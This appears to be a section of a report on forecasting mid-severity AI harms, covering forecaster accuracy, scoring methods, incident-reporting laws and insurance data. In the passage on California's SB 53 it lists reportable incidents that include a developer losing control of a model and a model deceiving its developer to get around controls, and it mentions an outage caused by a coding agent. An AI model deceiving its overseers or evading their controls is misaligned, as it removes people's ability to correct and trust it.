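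Both explanations apply to mid-severity harm. It is hard to forecast yearly fraud losses more accurately than by extending the trend. For a rare infrastructure failure, the no-change rule predicts no failure every year, which is correct until the year one happens. The rule's accuracy in a short test is therefore no reason to use it when planning for such a failure.

#### Faster AI, slower harm

On AI the participants made a consistent mistake. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened:

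| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, reading questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected this hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram (superforecasters) or $3.50 (experts) in 2024, and it cost $7.50. The four AI results are not independent, since a person who underestimated the overall pace of AI would have got all of them wrong. The questions about harm have the same problem.

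On the ten Metaculus questions, by contrast, the large errors were overestimates. Like many other people, forecasters expected more AI interference in the 2024 election than anyone reported.

These results are compatible, because a more capable system does not automatically cause more harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* gives a plausible reason: AI lowers propagandists' cost of producing false content, but not of getting people to see it. A forecaster should therefore correct for underestimated capabilities without assuming that every harm will also arrive early. The correction matters most where lack of skill has been the main obstacle, as it was with the old flaws in PHP.

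#### Metaculus on AI questions

In 2023 Metaculus analysed its record on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. The community forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207. A version that gave more weight to successful forecasters and pushed the result away from 50% scored 0.182. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.250.

Critics had called Metaculus's AI forecasts close to chance, citing a score of 0.237 on a smaller set of questions. Metaculus replied with a simulation that assumed the crowd's probabilities were exactly right and repeatedly drew random outcomes for the 64 questions. Even this perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than the real crowd's 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a good defence against the charge of guessing, but it also means that 64 questions are too few to establish good calibration.

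*Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information* compares the Metaculus community's forecasts with a mechanical rule. If *s* of the previous *n* questions in a category resolved as yes, the rule gives the next one a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so three yeses in ten questions lead to a probability of 33%. The rule scored 0.248 on AI questions and 0.247 across all subjects, while the community scored 0.210 and 0.127.

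So the crowd's forecasts about AI are more accurate than a crude base rate, but by a much smaller margin than on other subjects. The base rate is also a far weaker benchmark than the two in the tournament, because it combines unrelated questions and uses no data on the one being forecast.

Metaculus's 64 questions covered subjects such as funding, laws and hardware as well as AI capabilities. Good calibration on those questions would still be weak evidence of accuracy on harms with a 1% chance. A crowd can be well calibrated on events it rates at 40% and still be ten times too high or too low on rare ones, and 64 questions would probably be too few to detect the error.

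#### Professionals against bots

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on some kinds of question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026. A year earlier, the gap had been about 20 points. The latest gap was far too small to distinguish from luck (*p* = 0.935). Any remaining difference between the teams was small compared with the variation between questions, though the result doesn't prove that they were equally good.

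Adding more bots did not improve accuracy. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so choosing good forecasters mattered more than having many.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a separate benchmark. But on part of that benchmark, forecasters can see a prediction market's current price. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it, so a bot could do well by copying the price. For a rare AI harm, the only market price may come from a few people betting play money.

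The bots have also shown skill mainly on short-term questions. In the spring 2026 comparison, Metaculus scored 297 questions due to resolve between January and May. Bots that are good at reading the news and finding past rates should be useful for forecasting next year's fraud losses or incident counts. Their skill carries over less well to forecasting a $10 billion failure, because they have no record of AI-caused disasters to learn from beyond what is public.

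The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks, so one cannot simply adopt the most accurate forecasters' probability of catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments suit such risks poorly because feedback on accuracy is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. Both problems are smaller for mid-severity harms, at least where someone publishes an annual total.

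### Scoring forecasts of counts and losses

A yearly total also gives more information than a yes or no answer. If losses turn out to be $26 billion, a forecast of $27 billion is much closer than one of $60 billion, but both would be correct if the question were only whether losses will exceed $25 billion.

The usual way to score a whole distribution is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

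CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − *I*(*x*))² d*x*.

*F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the total will be at most *x*. *I*(*x*) is 1 if the actual total was at most *x* and 0 otherwise. The expression in the integral is the Brier score for the threshold *x*, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Lower scores are better. For counts of incidents, a sum over whole numbers replaces the integral.

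Three hypothetical forecasters predict a year's fraud losses. Ana spreads the probability evenly between $20 billion and $32 billion, Ben spreads it evenly between $28 billion and $32 billion, and Cora says exactly $27 billion. Suppose losses come to $26 billion. Below that figure, Ana's *F* rises from 0 to 0.5 while *I* is 0. Above it, her *F* rises from 0.5 to 1 while *I* is 1. Each range adds $0.5 billion to her score, for a total of $1 billion.

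| Forecast | Score if losses are $26 billion | Score if losses are $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: $20–32 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Ben: $28–32 billion | $3.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Cora: exactly $27 billion | $1.0 billion | $3.0 billion |

Ben's precision improves his score when the total falls inside the range and worsens it considerably when it doesn't. For a single-number forecast like Cora's, the CRPS is the size of the error. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their real beliefs, as with the Brier score.

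Metaculus used this method on 88 numerical AI questions, with each question's range rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the range. This was a clearer success than the yes-or-no results. In Metaculus's simulations, a score as bad as 0.172 occurred by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

Forecasts of rare, heavy losses remain difficult to evaluate. For example, a cloud failure might have a 10% chance each year of costing $10 billion. A forecaster who predicts exactly these odds gets an error score of $0.1 billion in a year without the failure and $8.1 billion in a year with it, for an average of $0.9 billion. A forecaster who always predicts zero loss gets an error score of zero in a year without the failure and $10 billion in a year with it, for an average of $1 billion. The correct forecast therefore has the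 lower error in the long run, even though it scores worse in nine years out of ten on average.

The CRPS also gives large totals more weight. A 20% error on $20 billion carries about 20 times the penalty of a 20% error on $1 billion, so one big category can determine the result. Scoring the logarithms of the losses avoids this, but it doesn't work for years with no losses because zero has no logarithm.

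### Errors that calibration cannot reveal

Even thousands of resolved questions would only show whether forecasters had predicted the official answers. Those answers can differ from what happened, and the questions may not cover the harms that matter.

#### The judge's verdict

Manifold's market *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* includes several options that depend heavily on interpretation. In May 2025, traders put the chance of a deadly autonomous-vehicle accident with a driver present at 77%. Any level of self-driving counts, but the accident must result from a fault in the system, not driver error.

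OECD's *China Delays Mass Production of Self-Driving Cars After Fatal AI Crash* (2025) describes a case that could fit. A car in assisted-driving mode failed to handle a construction zone, and people died. But the system had issued warnings before the crash, so a judge could blame the driver. A 77% forecast would score 0.05 if the judge counted the case as a yes and 0.59 if the option resolved as no.

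Another option, at 54%, required a deadly accident with no driver present. In January 2025, a speeding car hit stopped traffic that included an empty robotaxi. NBC Bay Area described the collision as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, but the question's creator had said that a crash would not count if someone else drove into the autonomous car.

Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* was to be judged by Rob Toews, the Forbes columnist who had made the prediction. The market's creator promised to follow his later verdict even if others disagreed. The market put the probability at 40%, and one trader wrote that they would happily bet it down to 20% if the criteria were stricter, attributing half of the probability to Toews's likely generosity as judge.

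A lack of evidence usually makes a question more likely to resolve as no. A moderator on Manifold, for example, was inclined to resolve a question about faked audio in an election campaign as no by default, and asked whether anyone had sources for a yes. This default is sensible, but it can hide errors in the forecasts. If 10% of the harms in a set of questions happen and judges find evidence for only half of those, forecasters who gave each harm a 5% chance will look perfectly calibrated.

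Some forecasts contradict each other. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* records Manifold prices of 56% for an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people and 55% for one that kills at least 1,000. The first cannot be more likely than the second. The gap is tiny, but checks like this are useful for rare harms because they don't require anyone to wait for an outcome or judge it.

#### Which questions get asked and answered

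People write questions about dangers they have already imagined. None of the ten Metaculus questions concerned investment fraud, a stalled fleet of driverless taxis or an outage caused by a coding agent. Forecasters could have been perfectly calibrated on all ten and still given no warning of these harms, which soon followed. Question writers can also make a platform's record look better than it is, even unintentionally, by including many questions with obvious answers.

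The questions that resolve first are also unrepresentative. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 questions about when something would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters had expected. Events that take longer than expected had not yet had time to happen, so these results are only weak evidence that forecasters tend to predict dates that are too late.

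Questions about whether a disaster will happen before 2032 have the same problem. Suppose 100 of them each have a 20% chance of resolving as yes, spread evenly over six years. After one year about three will have resolved, all as yes, because a question can resolve as no only at the deadline. Anyone who scored only those three would conclude that 20% was far too low. Scoring all the questions with the same deadline together, after it has passed, avoids this.

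#### Forecasts that prompt prevention

A good forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of ten harms a 30% chance, and their warnings lead companies to fix five of the problems, which cuts the chance of each of those five to 5%. The expected number of harms falls from 3 to 1.75, and the forecasters will look too pessimistic because their warnings reduced the risk.

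Forecasts may have helped prevent harm before the 2024 American election, but the evidence is mixed. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) recounts that the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls within days of the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. The commission acted after a real incident, so the ban is little evidence of whether forecasts prevent harm. The ban could still have stopped later calls, in which case a forecast made before it would have been too high for a reason that was hard to foresee.

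Saeri and colleagues asked for forecasts with and without new safeguards, which separates the danger from the response to it. But only the forecast that matches what governments and companies actually do can be scored. Forecasters could at least name the safeguard in advance and give a separate probability that someone will adopt it. Otherwise, they can excuse any forecast that was too high by saying that people listened to the warning.

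## Would mandatory reporting and insurance claims give better base rates?

Most records of AI harm exist because a journalist wrote a story or a victim filled in a form. A company that must report harm by law, or that wants an insurer to pay for it, has a much stronger reason to record it. Crash reports for driverless cars show how useful compulsory data can be. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have extended compulsory reporting to other AI systems, but little of the mid-severity fraud and disruption is likely to reach the authorities this way.

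### What companies must report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of regulated products, or systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing and running critical infrastructure. The company that provides the system must report any "serious incident", which means one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
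- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets reporting deadlines of two days for infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other incidents. Reports go to national authorities, which must pass them on to the Commission.

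The Commission's draft guidance interprets "indirectly" broadly. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the term covers a wrong reading of a medical scan that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The guidance is much stricter about disruptions to infrastructure. A disruption counts as irreversible if, for example, engineers have to rebuild equipment or essential records are lost. A stoppage of a few hours, like the one that trapped taxi passengers in Wuhan, would probably not qualify.

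Article 73's reporting duty has no practical effect yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI systems, to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, does not list Article 73 among the postponed rules, so the duty formally began in August 2026. But the law did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, and until those rules apply, no system falls under the duty. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates for incident reporting.

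Even then, the Act will generally cover systems already on the market only once their design changes significantly. If it covers 20% of the systems in use in 2028 and 50% in 2030, reports will rise 2.5-fold even if harm doesn't change.

A separate duty in Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. It is not yet clear which incidents count. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required a report that OpenAI filed. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. The first counts will therefore depend partly on how cautiously each company's lawyers interpret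 the duty.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of "frontier" models, which take the most computing power to train. They must report a "critical safety incident", and Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
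- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or losses. A purely financial harm therefore has to reach the upper part of the mid-severity band to qualify, though a single injury can be enough if a developer loses control of a model.

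New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Duty | Who reports | In force in early December 2026? | Deadline | What the authorities must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Not in practice | 2, 10 or 15 days | Nothing |
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Yes | "Without undue delay" | Nothing |
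| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | No | 72 hours | Yearly report |

A forecaster could use California's yearly summary to settle a question about the number of critical safety incidents. But the summary will combine incidents, and the public cannot request the individual reports. None of these laws makes companies report how much their systems are used, so a rise in reports could reflect wider use alone.

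### A $200 million voice-cloning fraud

Suppose a gang uses a commercial voice cloner to defraud 20,000 people of $10,000 each, half of them in the EU and half in the United States. The total loss of $200 million is well within the mid-severity band.

No one would have to report this fraud under Article 73, even after 2027. Voice cloning is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list also excludes software that only confirms a customer's identity and software that detects financial fraud, either of which might have stopped the gang. If the gang had also used a leading general-purpose model to write its scripts, Article 55 might apply, but only if the model's provider found out. It is unclear whether stolen money counts as "serious harm to property". The test in the draft guidance on Article 73 is damage above 5% of an asset's purchase price, which makes little sense for cash.

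A specialised voice cloner is unlikely to count as a frontier model under SB 53. Even if it did, and all 20,000 thefts counted as a single incident, the losses would be a fifth of the $1 billion threshold. Nobody was injured, the gang kept control of the software, and the software did not deceive its developer. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, so the result there would be the same.

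The fraud would appear in older records instead. If Americans reported it as often as Gallup's respondents reported scams of $2,000 or more, about 2,000 of the 10,000 American victims, with total losses of about $20 million, would tell the federal government, though some would not mention AI.

American banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, which in November 2024 asked them to mark cases of deepfake fraud with a key term. These reports are confidential, but a published yearly total of the marked cases and their value would probably help someone forecasting AI fraud more than any of the three AI laws. The total would still leave out fakes that nobody recognised.

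Infrastructure failures will also mostly end up in other records. If a provider of a system for a sensitive use already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Freshfields gives EU cybersecurity and financial resilience rules as examples. This spares companies from reporting the same failure twice, but a count of Article 73 reports will omit many of the outages that a forecaster wants to include.

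Since 11 September 2026, the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* has also required manufacturers to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. These reports could help establish how often attacks happen, but forecasters would still have to estimate AI's share.

### Designing a register for forecasters

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, examines incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. It identifies seven design choices: the system's purpose, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made.

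The purpose of a reporting system affects most of its other design choices. A system for learning from mistakes needs people to speak freely, but one for holding companies to account may punish them for what they say. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, and suggest that governments may need separate ones. Forecasters have a third purpose, which is to measure how often harm occurs. For that, stable rules and nearly complete reporting matter more than detailed explanations.

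Voluntary reporting systems rarely provide good base rates. Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent more than two million reports to a confidential American aviation system run by NASA. People trust the system because NASA does not regulate airlines. But when the rail regulator copied the idea, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Voluntary reports can reveal a new danger, but their number depends heavily on who takes part.

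Near misses appeal to forecasters because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. Forecasters need about 100 cases to estimate an event's rate to within about 10%. Collecting that many would take about a century for a harm that happens once a year on average, but four months for near misses that happen 300 times a year.

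However, a forecaster has to know how many near misses there are per harm. A register with 3,000 near misses would imply ten harms if there were 300 near misses per harm, but about 37 if there were 82. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and it would change whenever safeguards improved. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses.

They also found gaps in basic information. The Commission's draft template asks for an incident's end date without defining it, so one company might give the day it fixed the software and another the day the harm stopped. Companies also can't report incidents they don't notice. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

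#### One failure in 400 places

Forecasters most need a way to count a single failure that recurs across many deployments. Suppose a faulty update to an AI model costs 400 companies $100,000 each. The total is $40 million, a mid-severity harm, but each company may consider its own loss too small to report.

If all 400 do report it, the count can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose two faulty updates happen in ten years, producing 800 reports, or an average of 80 a year. A forecaster who treated the reports as independent would conclude that a year without any is practically impossible. But with 0.2 faulty updates a year, the chance of a year without one is e^(−0.2), or about 82%.

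Counting each update as one incident would correct the frequency but hide how large each incident was. A register should therefore record the shared cause, the number of deployments affected and the total loss. Sidhu and colleagues propose an identification number that links a company's first report to its later ones. An authority could also give all reports with the same cause a common number. Someone would have to establish the cause first, but the evidence may be spread across the developer, a cloud provider and hundreds of customers.

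### Cost, over-reporting and secrecy

Reporting takes staff time, some of which is wasted when requirements overlap. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have created at least 45 requirements to report cybersecurity incidents. Regulators could reduce the burden by letting companies send a short first report and add details later, as Article 73 does, or by having several agencies accept the same form. A shared form would also make the data easier to combine.

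A low threshold can give an agency too many trivial reports. The usual solution is to require reports only for severe harm and make the rest voluntary. Over-reporting is less of a problem for forecasters, who can filter out small cases if each report includes the loss. A vague threshold is a bigger problem. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

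The strongest objection to mandatory reporting is that companies may hide evidence if reports can be used against them in court. Some firms keep fewer records for this reason, which would make the data worse. Legal protection seems to help. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports.

An agency can calculate a base rate from dates, types of harm, losses and exposure, without names, so it could keep the reports secret and publish the totals. This works well for thousands of frauds but less well for frontier models, which have so few developers that readers might guess which one was responsible. At a 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University recommended a federal database, with both mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports.

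Mandatory reporting may also reduce the harm it measures. A study cited by Wei and Heim found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%. A forecaster who used the rate from before such a law would therefore predict too many thefts after it took effect.

### What insurance claims reveal

Insurers check losses before paying, so a paid claim is usually better evidence of a loss than a victim's own estimate. Insurers also know how many policies they have sold, which gives them the denominator for a base rate. If 2,000 companies hold the same AI policy for a year and six make a valid claim, the rate is 0.3% per year. Neither news databases nor the new reporting laws provide this denominator.

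Insurance claims show only insured losses, and the insured share varies too much for any single multiplier to convert claims into total losses. Marks & Spencer received about £100 million from insurers after its 2025 cyberattack, about a third of what it had expected to lose. Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no cyber policy in force when hackers stopped its factories, so Britain's costliest cyberattack would have added nothing to a total of cyber claims. For the CrowdStrike outage, Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion loss.

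Fraud is even harder to see in insurance claims. Few individuals have insurance against scams, and company policies often have a low limit for payments that an employee was tricked into making. With a limit of $250,000, a $25 million theft would appear as a claim for 1% of the loss.

Changes in insurance coverage can also be mistaken for changes in harm. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. If many insurers adopt such exclusions, AI claims under ordinary policies will fall even if AI does more damage.

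Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that covers companies for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly. Claims on such policies would clearly concern AI, so they are promising data. But the buyers may not be typical. An insurer that tests systems before covering them will have safer customers than average, while companies that already expect trouble are more likely to want cover.

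### Why a price is not a probability

A forecaster might hope to work out the chance of a disaster from the price of insuring against it. In simplified form,

price = (expected claims + cost of capital) ÷ (1 − share of price spent on expenses).

The cost of capital is the return that investors demand on money the insurer must keep ready to pay claims. In an invented example, a policy pays $100 million if a major AI failure happens, and the yearly chance is 1%, so expected claims are $1 million a year. The insurer keeps an extra $60 million ready, and investors want a 10% yearly return on it, or $6 million. If expenses take 20% of the price, the policy costs ($1 million + $6 million) ÷ 0.8, or $8.75 million a year.

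Dividing the price by the payout would give a chance of 8.75%, almost nine times the true one. The price also responds weakly to the risk. If the chance doubled to 2%, the price would rise only 14%, to $10 million, and a change in investors' demands could easily hide that increase.

Prices are more informative for frequent, independent losses. If an insurer expects $50 million in small fraud claims and needs only $10 million of extra capital, the same formula gives a price of about $64 million, 28% above the expected claims. AI failures that hit many customers at once are both hard to count and expensive to insure because the losses are linked. The insurer may have to pay hundreds of claims together, so it needs far more capital than for the same number of unrelated losses.

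Insurers also charge more when they have little data, so a high price or an exclusion may reflect their uncertainty rather than a belief that the risk is high. A new insurer might charge too little to win customers. Price is therefore weak evidence of how high a rare risk is. A large price change for the same cover is somewhat better evidence that the risk has changed, provided that prices for unrelated cover stay steady.

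Forecasters would learn more from the claims themselves. American insurers already report their cyber premiums and losses to state regulators, which publish yearly totals. Regulators could ask for the same figures for AI policies, along with the number of policies, their coverage limits and how many claims share a cause.
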